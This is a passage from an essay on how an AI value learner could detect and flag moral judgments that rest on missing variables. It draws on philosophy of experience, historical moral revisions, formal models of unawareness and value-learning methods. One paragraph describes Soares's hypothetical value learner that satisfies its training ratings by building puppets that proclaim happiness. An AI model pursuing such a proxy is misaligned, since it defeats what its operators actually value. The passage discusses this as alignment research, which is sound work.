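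The most important reply in practice is that people can pass on the moral content in words. Most doctors who treat kidney stones have never had one, but they know from their patients that the pain is terrible, roughly how it compares with childbirth, and what people would give up to end it. Derek Ball and Michael Tye argue that Mary has the concept of red before she leaves the room, because she can borrow it from the people who taught her the word. Torin Alter replies that someone can borrow a concept without mastering it. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) describes a being with language but no senses. It could use "red" knowledgeably in conversation, but its understanding would be partial and would depend on other speakers. The paper leaves open whether language models are such beings.

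Borrowed concepts may be good enough for most moral purposes. Some evidence comes from a 2006 study by Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer of twelve patients with congenital insensitivity to pain. When the patients read descriptions of painful situations, they rated the pain lower than other people did, and their ratings varied more. But they judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people. They had spent their lives among people who feel pain, so they knew that it was bad, but they were less reliable about how bad it was when the person in pain gave them no sign.

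Some philosophers think that pain is bad only because people dislike it. If so, a model's ignorance would matter even less, because the model could read about what people dislike or ask the man with the broken finger. Kahane, in *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, argues against one popular case for this view. Even if people could have a pain sensation without disliking it, and even if that sensation would not be bad, ordinary pain could still be bad because of how it feels. Lee adds that if people dislike pain because it hurts, how it feels still explains why it is bad.

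François Kammerer doubts that introspection is a reliable guide to whether pain is bad. *Ethics without sentience*, a forum summary of his work, describes his complaint that people treat sentience as a "magic bullet," a single property that gives a creature special moral status, because the value of feelings seems obvious. If that appearance is misleading, a model without feelings would lack only the experience that misleads people. Human judgments about pain would then need the flag as much as the model's. It is hard to doubt that pain is bad while you are in pain, but Kammerer would presumably say that this sense of certainty is the problem.

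These positions differ on what Mary learns, but most support similar flags for everyday questions. A model can be confident that pain is bad but should be less confident about how bad an unfamiliar pain is. It should flag its judgment most clearly when nobody who has had the experience can describe it.

### Having experiences and having concepts of them

Whether an AI has experiences is a different question from whether it has good concepts of human experience. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) uses Jackson's argument to make half of this point. It argues that a model can talk fluently about consciousness because the topic is in its training data, so its fluency does not show that it feels anything.

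Having experiences would not be enough either. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin imagined Marianna, who, like Mary, grows up without color. Before going outside, she spends time in a room with red chairs, blue tables and abstract paintings, but nothing whose color she could have looked up. She now knows, in a sense, what it is like to see blue, but she may believe that the sky looks to other people the way the red chairs look to her. An AI that had feelings of some kind could be in a similar position, with no way to tell which of its states, if any, resembled the one that people call pain.

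Researchers can study a model's concepts without settling whether it has experiences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares a concept to an entry in a codebook. Text contains the relations among the entries, such as which ones are similar, but not their sensory content. Consistent with this, *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) reports that language models represented the more abstract features of concepts much as people do, but matched people much less closely on sensory and movement-related features.

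Training on images doesn't reliably close the gap. GPT-4, which learned from images as well as text, was closer to people than GPT-3.5 on visual features. But in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models trained with images did no better than text-only ones on a test of sensory contrasts, and accuracy ranged from 50% to 70%. The same paper compares the models with people born blind, who can learn a good deal about shape, texture and size from descriptions but in one experiment had great difficulty sorting animals by color.

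Part of the gap may come from models failing to use what they have learned. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), adding a sensory cue to the prompt moved a text-only model's internal representations closer to those of models trained on images or sound. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) cites evidence that text-only models acquire concepts that function much like those of models trained on captioned images. Some of the models in these studies are far weaker than current ones. The tests also concern properties like color and texture. A model could do badly on them and still know that burns are terrible, and image data does not include the sensation of pain anyway.

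### When the sufferer could not say, or nobody believed it

When someone who is suffering can't speak, or speaks and isn't believed, others have only outward signs to go on. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* explains that these signs can't settle whether someone is in pain, because a stoic can hide pain and a good actor can fake it. The signs are still evidence, in the way that a fever is evidence of flu without proving it, and a doctor would be foolish to ignore them.

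In four well-known cases, research on minds changed how people applied a moral concept. None is a clear example of a missing variable, because in each case somebody already had a word for what was in doubt. More often, people treated an unsettled variable as settled.

**Infant pain.** Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anesthetic, after paralyzing them with a drug. Many doctors believed that a newborn's nervous system was too immature to feel pain, or that the baby wouldn't remember it. In 1941 the psychologist Myrtle McGraw had reported that some babies only hours or days old didn't visibly react to a pinprick. Doctors also feared, with better reason, that a strong anesthetic would kill a sick premature baby.

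In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues published a randomized trial of sixteen premature babies having heart surgery. All received nitrous oxide and a paralyzing drug, and half also received fentanyl, a strong painkiller. The babies without fentanyl had much larger surges of stress hormones and more complications after the operation. That year the American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors to decide about anesthetics for newborns on the same medical grounds as for older patients.

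The trial did not settle whether infants feel pain, because it measured stress hormones rather than feeling. It still changed practice, because it showed that withholding the painkiller was more dangerous than giving it. Others had raised the alarm before the trial was published, including Jill Lawson, who went public in 1986 after learning that her premature son had been awake and paralyzed during heart surgery in 1985. A doctor in 1980 could have written a very good flag by saying there was a 30% chance that babies felt the operation and proposing to compare babies who got the painkiller with babies who did not.

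**Shell shock.** During the First World War, British military courts sentenced men to death for desertion and cowardice. In February 1915 the psychologist Charles Myers published an account of three soldiers who had lost some of their memory, sight, smell and taste after shells burst near them. He called their condition shell shock. Many doctors at first suspected physical damage from the blast, but they soon saw the same symptoms in men who had been nowhere near an explosion.

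Private Harry Farr spent about five months in hospital with shell shock in 1915. The next year he refused to go to the front line and told his court martial that he could not stand it. The army shot him for cowardice in October 1916.

The gap differed from person to person. An officer who had only ever thought of courage as a matter of will was close to missing the variable altogether. Doctors knew of lasting nervous illness after railway and factory accidents, which the neurologist Hermann Oppenheim had written about in 1889, but they were still arguing about its cause. By the time of Farr's trial, the army had a name for his condition and doctors who could examine him, so it was mostly an unmeasured fact.

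Practice changed slowly. In 1922 a War Office committee still regarded cowardice as a military crime, but accepted that what looked like cowardice might be beyond a man's control and that doubtful cases needed a specialist. Parliament abolished the death penalty for cowardice and desertion in 1930. Psychology was not the only reason, since many of the campaigners opposed such executions whatever the man's state of mind. In 2006 Parliament pardoned 306 executed soldiers as a group without trying to decide which of them had been ill, and by then nobody could have found out.

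**Awareness in patients thought to be vegetative.** Bryan Jennett and Fred Plum named the persistent vegetative state in 1972. Patients in this state sometimes open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. The diagnosis affects what doctors think they owe a patient. In 1993 Britain's highest court allowed doctors to stop feeding Tony Bland, partly on the ground that a man with no awareness had no interest in being kept alive.

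In 1994 an American task force on the vegetative state did flag that a patient might be aware and show no evidence of it, but it judged this too rare to interfere with a careful diagnosis by experts.

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through the rooms of her house. Each request produced the same pattern of brain activity as in healthy volunteers. In 2010 Martin Monti and colleagues tested 54 patients with severe disorders of consciousness, and five could do the tasks. One of the five used them to answer yes-or-no questions. When doctors examined the five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in three but none in the other two. A larger study in 2024 found hidden responses in 60 of 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands,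 though not all of these patients had been diagnosed as vegetative.

In 1994 the task force recognized that patients might be aware without showing it in their behavior, but it probably underestimated how likely this was. Brain scans later made it possible to detect awareness in some of these patients, though failing the test does not rule it out, since the patient may be asleep or deaf. In 2018 the American Academy of Neurology advised that doctors could use such tests when repeated bedside examinations left them in doubt. Finding awareness does not settle decisions about treatment. It might be a reason to keep someone alive, to treat pain that no one had suspected, or to ask the patient what they want.

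**Fish and crustaceans.** Many people have assumed that fish and lobsters feel nothing, or nothing that matters. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues found that trout have nerve endings in their heads that respond to damage. When they injected the fish's lips with bee venom or acid, the trout rocked from side to side and took much longer to start eating again, and some of those given acid rubbed their lips in the gravel. Skeptics reply that fish have no cortex, so these may be reactions without feeling. Doctors once made a similar argument about newborns, whose cortex they thought too undeveloped, but its failure there doesn't show that it fails for fish.

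People have long pointed out that we don't know for certain which animals are sentient. Switzerland has required cooks to stun lobsters before boiling them since 2018. In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies for the British government. They chose eight criteria for sentience, such as whether an animal trades off an injury against a reward, and stated how confident they were that each group of animals met each one. They found strong evidence of sentience in true crabs, somewhat less in lobsters, and less again in some shrimps, which researchers had hardly studied. The next year Parliament included crabs, lobsters and their relatives in a new law. The law set up a committee to report on whether ministers take proper account of animal welfare, but it did not ban boiling the animals alive.

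## How an agent can reason about possibilities it cannot describe

People who argued about newborns and lobsters could name what was in doubt. A vet examining the mirror-imaged dog in 1800 would have been unaware of molecular handedness. Unawareness means having no representation of a possibility, which is different from thinking it improbable. Someone who thinks a coin will almost never land on its edge can still bet that it will, but the vet could not have bet on handedness. The vet could still have suspected that bodies have properties nobody has thought of yet. This suspicion is awareness of unawareness, and economists and philosophers have tried to work out how an agent could give it a probability and act on it.

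### Why the standard model leaves no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent what an agent knows with a list of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. The agent rules out some states and knows whatever is true in all the others. Someone who hears that a hidden die shows an even number has three states left, and knows that it doesn't show a five.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, showed that this framework breaks down under three assumptions that seem hard to deny:

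- Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't know that it is true, and doesn't know that they don't know it.
- Nobody knows, of a specific possibility, that they are unaware of it. The vet can't think, "I am unaware of molecular handedness."
- Someone who is unaware of a possibility is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the vet is unaware of handedness. The third assumption implies that the vet is also unaware of the claim "I am unaware of handedness." The first then implies that the vet doesn't know that they don't know this claim. But the second implies that nobody could ever know the claim, so "the vet doesn't know it" is true in every state. An agent in the standard framework knows everything that is true in every state, so the vet does know that they don't know the claim. This contradiction means the vet can't be unaware of handedness.

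In symbols, let Ω be the set of all states and E the set in which some claim is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows the claim, U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of it, and ¬ means "not." Then

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

so there is no state in which the agent is unaware of anything. Weakening the framework doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues also tried requiring only that an agent who is aware of a claim knows trivial truths about it, such as "if it is raining, it is raining." An agent who is unaware of one thing is then unaware of everything and knows nothing.

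They trace the problem to using the same states to describe the world both as the economist sees it, with knowledge of handedness, and as the vet sees it. They sketch a repair that gives the vet separate, less complete states, in which claims about handedness are neither true nor false.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that the proof needs the three assumptions to hold in every state, including states included only to represent what the agent mistakenly considers possible. The contradiction disappears if the assumptions need to hold only in states that represent real situations. But they also found a new problem. If anyone who is aware of "A and B" must be aware of A and of B, and anyone who is aware of "not A" must be aware of A, then an agent who is aware of anything is aware of everything. They think the assumption about "A and B" fails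 for some kinds of awareness, because attending to something, having the concepts to think of it and being able to process it are different abilities.

The vet could still flag that a possibility may be missing. Under the second assumption, the vet cannot know which possibility it is, but Dekel and colleagues find it quite plausible that someone could know there is something they are unaware of.

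### Making room for a discovery

In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities and the agent scales up the probabilities of the rest. A discovery instead adds a possibility from outside the agent's hypothesis space, the set of possibilities to which it can assign a probability. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes that the agent then run the ordinary procedure backward, scaling down the probabilities of the old possibilities to make room for the new one while preserving their ratios.

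Suppose a child in 1800 falls ill after drinking milk that smelled fresh. The parents think it 90% likely that the child was frail and 10% likely that the dairyman kept a dirty dairy, in which case they would blame him. Then they learn that cows can carry living things, too small to see, that make people ill. The cow may have been infected even if the dairy was clean. If they give this new explanation a probability of 20%, they multiply each old probability by 0.8, which gives 72% for frailty and 8% for a dirty dairy. Frailty is still nine times as likely as a dirty dairy. If a test later showed that the cow was not infected, ordinary updating would restore the original 90% and 10%.

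The rule doesn't supply the 0.2. Karni and Vierø answer that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply its starting probabilities either. Even given the 0.2, an agent with several actions to choose from may not know how to divide it among the new states. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show that the division is settled if the outcomes of different actions are independent, but point out that they often aren't. For example, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

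A more serious objection is that a discovery can be evidence about the old possibilities. Once the parents know that invisible living things cause disease, they have a new reason to think that dirt could spoil milk without making it smell. They might reasonably end up with the numbers in the last column.

| Explanation | Before the discovery | After, keeping the ratio | After, treating the discovery as evidence |
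|---|---|---|---|
| The child was frail | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| The dairy was dirty | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| The cow was infected, the dairy clean | not considered | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Parents who kept the ratio would now suspect the dairyman less, even though the discovery should have made them suspect him more.

*Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, by Steele and Stefánsson, gives several cases of this kind. In one, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning your surprise party. You had not thought of that, and it makes an affair less likely compared with their simply being good friends.

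A defender of the rule can say that the parents first became aware of a possibility, which left the ratio unchanged, and then learned something from it, which changed the ratio. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because no further evidence prompted the second step. Their criticism seems fair as a description of what the parents experienced, but the two steps could still be useful for a machine, which could add the new possibility and then check whether it bears on the old ones.

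Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, shows why that check can't be purely formal. Suppose you hear someone singing in the shower of a flat, and think it equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the only tenant you know of. If it then occurs to you that there may be another tenant, you should think it less likely to be the landlord. Now suppose a fair coin is about to be tossed, and you believe that the tails side of every coin shows a lion. Learning that some show Stonehenge instead should not make you think heads any less likely. The two cases have the same formal structure, so you need to know about flats and coins to see that they should be treated differently. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes that an agent has to work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones before assigning probabilities.

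Other repairs are more modest. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism: A Generalization*, allow a discovery to rule out some old states. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, keep the ratio rule for pairs of possibilities that the discovery doesn't bear on. This is probably the right use of the rule, but someone still has to judge which pairs those are.

### A placeholder for the unknown

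A model has to flag that knowledge may be missing before anyone discovers what that knowledge is. In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Karni and Vierø add a placeholder meaning "none of the above" to the agent's list of consequences. The placeholder may stand for one undiscovered consequence, many, or none.

In their example, a patient chooses between two medicines for the same illness. Each may succeed or fail, which gives four states. If each may also do something that nobody has described, there are nine. One medicine has been in use for years, so the patient considers a surprise from it impossible, but the other is new and might have unknown side effects. The patient can assign a probability to such side effects without being able to say what they are.

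The patient also needs a utility for the placeholder. Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0, and that the old medicine works 60% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.6. The new one has a 70% chance of success, a 20% chance of failure and a 10% chance of doing something undescribed. If u is the utility of the undescribed consequence, then

expected utility of the new medicine = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × u = 0.7 + 0.1u

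A hopeful patient who sets u at 1, as good as a cure, gets an expected value of 0.8 for the new medicine and takes it. A cautious patient who sets u at −3 gets 0.4 and stays with the old one. Either patient would be indifferent if they set u at −1, which makes the unknown outcome worse than failure by the same amount that failure is worse than success.

Karni and Vierø interpret u as an attitude to the unknown, such as fear or excitement. An agent should keep u separate from the probability that the unknown occurs. A 10% chance of something worth −3 and a 30% chance of something worth −1 both subtract 0.3 from the total, so a nervous agent could act just as cautiously by exaggerating the probability. Doing this in a flag would mislead the reader and make the reported probability miscalibrated. The agent can instead treat an unknown wrong as very bad while still reporting that it is unlikely.

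Bets can separate the two numbers. Imagine that the patient lists every known effect of the new medicine and is offered $100 if it does something else. If the patient values this offer the same as a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100, the patient's probability of a surprise is 10%, provided that the money would be equally useful either way. Because the prize is money, the patient's dread of the side effect doesn't affect this number. Similarly, a model could flag a judgment by listing the known ways it might turn out wrong, then giving a probability that it will turn out wrong in some other way. A judge could score that probability later, even if nobody could have described the event beforehand.

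Some philosophers doubt that "none of the above" means anything definite. Steele and Stefánsson argue that it seems to require a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the known ones, which an agent with limited awareness doesn't have. De Canson defends placeholders of this kind in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. In their book, Steele and Stefánsson accept a narrower placeholder that stands for a broad class of possibilities the agent thinks it may later be able to spell out, and this is enough for the bet on the medicine.

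People can also disagree about how bad an agent should assume unknown consequences to be. According to Karni and Vierø, a model that Simon Grant and John Quiggin published in 2015 treats every unfavorable surprise as worse than every known consequence. Any action that could lead to such a surprise, however unlikely, then ranks below every action that couldn't, so an AI that reasoned this way would advise against almost anything new.

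A discovery can also raise the probability of further surprises. Explorers who chart a coast leave less of it to find, but when scientists discovered atoms and the structure of DNA, they learned that they had been more ignorant than they thought. Karni and Vierø's model allows for both cases. An agent that lowered its estimate after every discovery, assuming one fewer remained, would sometimes move it in the wrong direction.

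Planning far ahead is harder still because the agent will one day have preferences about things it can't yet describe. In Vierø's *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (2021), the agent uses a forecast of its future utility function. When its awareness grows, it may change its plan while still regarding the old one as right for what it was aware of at the time. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* raises the concern that AI systems might be unable to change plans this way because they had committed themselves to a strategy before thinking of some important hypothesis, such as a different attitude to fairness.

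### Referring to an unknown by its role

An agent can often say more about an unknown possibility than "none of the above." In the 1840s, women at Vienna's General Hospital gave birth in one of two clinics. About 10% of mothers died in the first, where doctors and students worked, compared with about 4% in the second, which midwives ran. Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the first clinic, had no concept of disease-causing bacteria. He could still think about "whatever makes the death rates differ," and he used this description to rule out causes. Overcrowding, for example, couldn't explain the difference, because the second clinic was more crowded.

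In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died of a similar illness after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis guessed that doctors were carrying something from corpses on their hands, and he made them wash in chlorinated lime. The next year, the death rate in the first clinic fell to just over 1%. He thought the cause was decaying matter, which was not quite right, but his description identified the cause well enough to save lives.

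A description of this kind has the form

there is some V such that V differs between case A and case B, and the verdict depends on V

V is a logical variable, so the agent doesn't have to specify what it stands for. In 2009, Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo built a logic in which an agent can know that there is a fact it is unaware of, because the agent can say "there is some fact" without naming one. This is compatible with Dekel and colleagues' second assumption, which only stops the agent from knowing which fact it is. Similarly, Karni and Vierø note that someone can promise to hand over a newly discovered consequence, "whatever it may be," and can keep the promise if one is discovered.

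Sometimes nothing fits the description. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to look for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune. In 1859 he tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way and proposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Mercury's orbit departs from Newton's predictions because his theory is slightly wrong, as Einstein showed in 1915. A flag that refers to something by its role should therefore include a probability that anything fills that role, and should assume no more than it needs to about what sort of thing it is.

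The vet in 1800 could use the same method by feeding the same meat to the mirrored dog and an ordinary littermate. When only the mirrored dog lost weight, the vet could refer to whatever made the meat nourish one dog and not the other. That description suggests an experiment with other foods. Before the dog lost weight, though, the vet would have had no difference to point to, and could only have said that the operation might have changed something important.

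### Learning from past surprises

An agent that has no contrast to work from can instead base its probability on experience. In their 2013 work on games, Grant and Quiggin describe players who notice that they have overlooked possibilities before and infer that they are probably overlooking some now. Steele and Stefánsson add that experience can show where to expect overlooked possibilities, since surprises are more common in new or very complicated situations. Their main example is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which nobody has tried at anything near the necessary scale.

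The philosopher Kyle Stanford made a similar argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when their evidence fitted another theory just as well. Nobody had thought of that other theory yet, but later scientists came to accept it. Stanford's examples include nineteenth-century theories of heredity. He concludes that today's scientists are probably also failing to conceive of serious alternatives. Critics reply that there are now far more scientists, who search more systematically, and that some modern theories have passed much harder tests. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises about the chemistry of table salt, but it helps less with animal feelings, where the tests are still weak.

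Evan Williams applied this kind of reasoning to ethics in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015). Nearly every past society did things on a large scale that we now consider terrible, usually without recognizing them as wrong, so ours probably does too. Williams also argues that a society can go badly wrong in many different ways and has to avoid all of them. If there were twenty independent ways, each with a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

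Williams's history is a poor guide to how often missing knowledge changes a verdict, because many past wrongs didn't depend on missing knowledge. Slaveholders, for example, could see and hear that the people they enslaved were suffering. To estimate a probability for flags, someone would have to count only the judgments that changed because people learned something, which would require many disputed decisions about what caused each change.

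### Estimating the chance of a new kind of discovery

Suppose someone had made such a count. A method from ecology and codebreaking could then estimate how often the next change will come from a kind of discovery that has never mattered before. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the central idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on German ciphers. A naturalist who has caught N butterflies wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet in the collection. The Good–Turing estimate is

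chance that the next is new ≈ (number of species caught exactly once) / N

A hypothetical record lists 40 occasions on which new knowledge led people to revise a value judgment, sorted by the kind of discovery responsible. Five kinds account for 12, 8, 6, 4 and 2 of the revisions, and the other 8 each came from a kind that appears only once. The estimated chance that the next revision will come from a kind not yet in the record is 8/40, or 20%.

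The estimate comes from the 8 singletons, the revisions whose kind appears only once among the 40. If the revisions arrived in random order, the latest was equally likely to be any of the 40, so there was an 8 in 40 chance that its kind was new when it arrived. The estimate assumes that the chance is about the same for the next revision. Steele and Stefánsson mention related work by Sandy Zabell, who showed how to assign probabilities to species nobody has seen without describing them.

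The 20% estimate is rough because it is based on only 40 revisions. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 34%, and even that assumes the revisions are independent draws from a process that doesn't change. Discoveries don't fit this assumption well. The microscope led to many revisions in quick succession, and one scandal in medicine often prompts people to look for others.

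We can check the 20% estimate and its interval against the order of the 40 revisions. If the order were random, we would expect about 5.8 cases in which two revisions in a row came from the same kind of discovery. A count of 20 would show that revisions of the same kind cluster, so the 40 revisions would contain less information than 40 independent ones and the interval should be wider. In a random order, we would also expect about two of the eight singletons to be among the last ten revisions, and the chance that all eight would be there is less than one in a million. If all eight were there, new kinds of discovery would almost certainly have become more common, and 20% would be too low for the next revision. AI systems that speed up research could cause such a shift.

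The estimate depends even more on how the revisions are sorted. Putting them all into a single category called "biology" would leave no singletons and give a zero chance of a new kind, while giving each discovery its own category would produce 40 singletons and a chance of 100%. Naturalists mostly agree on how to divide butterflies into species, but there is no such agreement on kinds of moral discovery. Researchers would have to fix the categories before anyone looked at the results, and report the estimate for several reasonable ways of drawing them.

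### Why a base rate cannot single out a judgment

The 20% applies only if a revision happens. Suppose that new knowledge overturns 2% of value judgments within some period, and that 20% of those changes come from a new kind of discovery. Then the chance that a given judgment will change in this way is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.4%. Among 1,000 judgments we would expect four such changes, and if the changes were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 98%.

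An agent with only these figures could be almost certain that some of its judgments rest on a missing variable without knowing which. It would have to give every judgment the same 0.4% chance of doing so, which would be no more useful for choosing a case to check than giving them all 50%. Stanford's and Williams's arguments have the same limitation, since they give us a reason to doubt our judgments in general but not to doubt one more than another.

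Even a crude sign of novelty would help an agent estimate which judgments are more likely to change. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 judgments concern situations unlike any on record, such as an animal after an unprecedented operation, and that three of the four changes occur among them. An agent that knew this would assign a 3% chance of change to each of the 100 and about 0.1% to each of the others, and its area under the ROC curve would rise from 0.5 to about 0.83. It still could not justifiably call any particular one of the 100 mistaken, since 97 of them would stand.

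## How a learner detects that its model of human values lacks a variable

An agent can infer from a base rate that some of its judgments rest on missing variables, but it needs evidence about particular cases to find out which ones. The people whose values it is learning can provide some of this evidence, since they often know things it doesn't. For example, a robot may lack a variable for how close its arm comes to someone's body, but the person sitting next to it is aware of the distance and will push the arm away if it gets too close.

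### Which gaps to ask about

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a hypothetical system that learns what to value from examples its operators have rated. They give high ratings to scenes of happy people and low ratings to scenes of pointless suffering. The simplest rule that fits these ratings may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and the system might then build puppets that do so. The operators included no low-rated examples of such puppets because it didn't occur to them that any were needed. Soares concluded that a safe value learner has to find the dimensions that might matter but that its training data don't cover, and ask its operators about them.

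Almost any set of examples leaves a huge number of dimensions uncovered. Soares warned that a system that asks about them might spend its first week on wind patterns and its second on elevation differences, and not ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers had lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but nothing in the rated examples shows this. A modern language model would probably put brains first, because its training text includes so much about what people care about. This helps with gaps that people would recognize as soon as someone mentioned them.

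A learner can also ask many sensible questions about the wrong thing. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a program from Tom Dietterich's laboratory that learned to identify bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy. The laboratory had prepared the slides for different kinds of bug on different days, and bubble size also varied from day to day, so the program had learned to tell the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles. If it had asked for help with borderline cases, it would have asked about medium-sized bubbles, and the answers would only have taught it where to draw the line between large and small ones. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* makes the same point about a network that learned to detect sunshine instead of tanks. The learner needs to notice that "bubbles" and "bugs" both fit its examples, and ask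 which one its trainers meant.

### Asking when the hypotheses disagree

Taylor and colleagues wrote their agenda in 2016 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment. One method they considered was KWIK learning, from Li, Littman and Walsh's *Knows What It Knows* (2008). MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* describes it as a game:

1. Someone secretly picks the true rule from a set of hypotheses that the learner has.
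2. In each round, the learner gets a new case and either answers or says "I don't know."
3. If an answer is wrong by more than a small tolerance, the learner loses.
4. If the learner says "I don't know," it gets to see a label for that case.

In the simplest version, the labels are always right. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answers only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Otherwise it says "I don't know" and receives the label, which rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with ten says it at most nine times. If "bubbles" and "bugs" were both among the ten, the learner would say "I don't know" the first time it saw one kind of bug surrounded by the other kind's bubbles.

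A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a probability instead of keeping or discarding it. If one variable represents how much bubble size matters, and the training slides leave its value uncertain, the learner will automatically be unsure about any slide whose classification depends on it. Taylor and colleagues point out that the hard part is having the right variables to begin with.

Both methods can fail without warning when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Suppose a KWIK learner in 1800 has three hypotheses about what makes milk wholesome, namely that it smells fresh, that it is from this morning, and that it comes from a cow that looks well. All three classify fresh milk from an infected cow with no symptoms as wholesome, so the learner does too. It asks for a label only when its hypotheses disagree, so it gets no label here that would reveal the error.

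The Bayesian learner has a different problem, which is that its probabilities have to add up to one. If its only two hypotheses gave the evidence probabilities of 2% and 0.1%, and it started out thinking them equally likely, it would end up 95% sure of the first. It would not notice that both had predicted the evidence badly. MIRI's proposed remedy is to assume that the learner's starting probabilities contain a "grain of truth":

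Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

Here f is a possible rule for labeling cases, P(f) is its probability under the unknown true distribution, Q(f) is the probability the learner gives it, and k is a fixed number. If k is 100 and P(f) is 50%, Q(f) must be at least 0.5%. This allows the learner to be badly wrong about the odds, but it gives zero probability to a rule that depends on a missing variable, so no value of k is large enough.

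Szita and Szepesvári's 2011 "agnostic" form of KWIK learning, which Taylor and colleagues also mention, tolerates some cases where every hypothesis is wrong. But the number of questions the learner asks can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for simple linear rules. If it doubled with each variable, twenty variables could take about a million questions.

### Inferring a goal and how well it explains the person

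*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in a robot arm that learns when people push it. The robot can calculate a few quantities, called features, such as the height of a cup above the table. A goal, written θ, is a list of weights for how much each feature matters. In one example, a woman pushes the arm because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but her push also moves the arm closer to the table, so an ordinary learner infers that she wants the cup carried lower.

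Their solution is to infer a second quantity, β, which measures how consistently the person is acting on some goal that the robot can represent. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the general form. If u is what the person did and C_θ(u) is its cost under goal θ, then

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / Σᵥ exp(−β C_θ(v))

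where the sum covers every action v that the person could have taken. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely whatever the goal. If β is large, the person almost always takes the cheapest one. After each action, the robot updates its joint probabilities b for the two unknowns:

new b(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × old b(θ, β)

If the most probable β is below a chosen threshold under every θ, the robot can stop and ask for help. Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights θ, because doubling them and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

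Suppose a person can push the arm in three ways, and each goal the robot can represent gives the pushes penalties of 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The person chooses the push with a penalty of 2 under every goal. The robot considers only two values of β, 0 and 2, and initially assigns each a probability of 1/2.

| Cost of the push | Probability if β = 0 | Probability if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.867 |
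| 1 | 0.333 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.016 |

The chosen push costs 2 under every goal, so the result is the same whichever goal the robot considers:

P(β = 0 | push) = (0.5 × 0.333) / (0.5 × 0.333 + 0.5 × 0.016) ≈ 95%

Equal starting odds make the alarm easier to trigger. If the robot initially gave β = 0 a probability of only 2%, one such push would raise it to 30% and a second to 90%.

The probability that β = 0 can overstate the probability that a variable is missing, because the person may have stumbled against the arm. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a gap in the robot's features from a poor model of how people act. If half of all unexplained pushes were accidents, a 95% probability that β = 0 would mean only about a 48% chance of a missing variable, so a robot that reported 95% in its flag would be badly calibrated.

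The test also gets weaker as the robot becomes able to represent more goals. Suppose it has a goal for each of the six ways to order the three pushes. Whichever push the person chooses, two of the goals rank it first, and under those two, β = 2 has a probability of 72%, so no single push can set off the alarm. If the person pushes once in each of the three ways, however, every goal ranks one of those pushes first, one second and one last, and the probability of β = 0 reaches 96% under all six.

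Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of their method, and it would probably be worse for language models. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer. A reward model can represent far more goals than the robot arm can, so a similar test would need a great many varied ratings to rule them all out. Disagreement among raters could also look like one person choosing at random.

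### Tests with a robot arm

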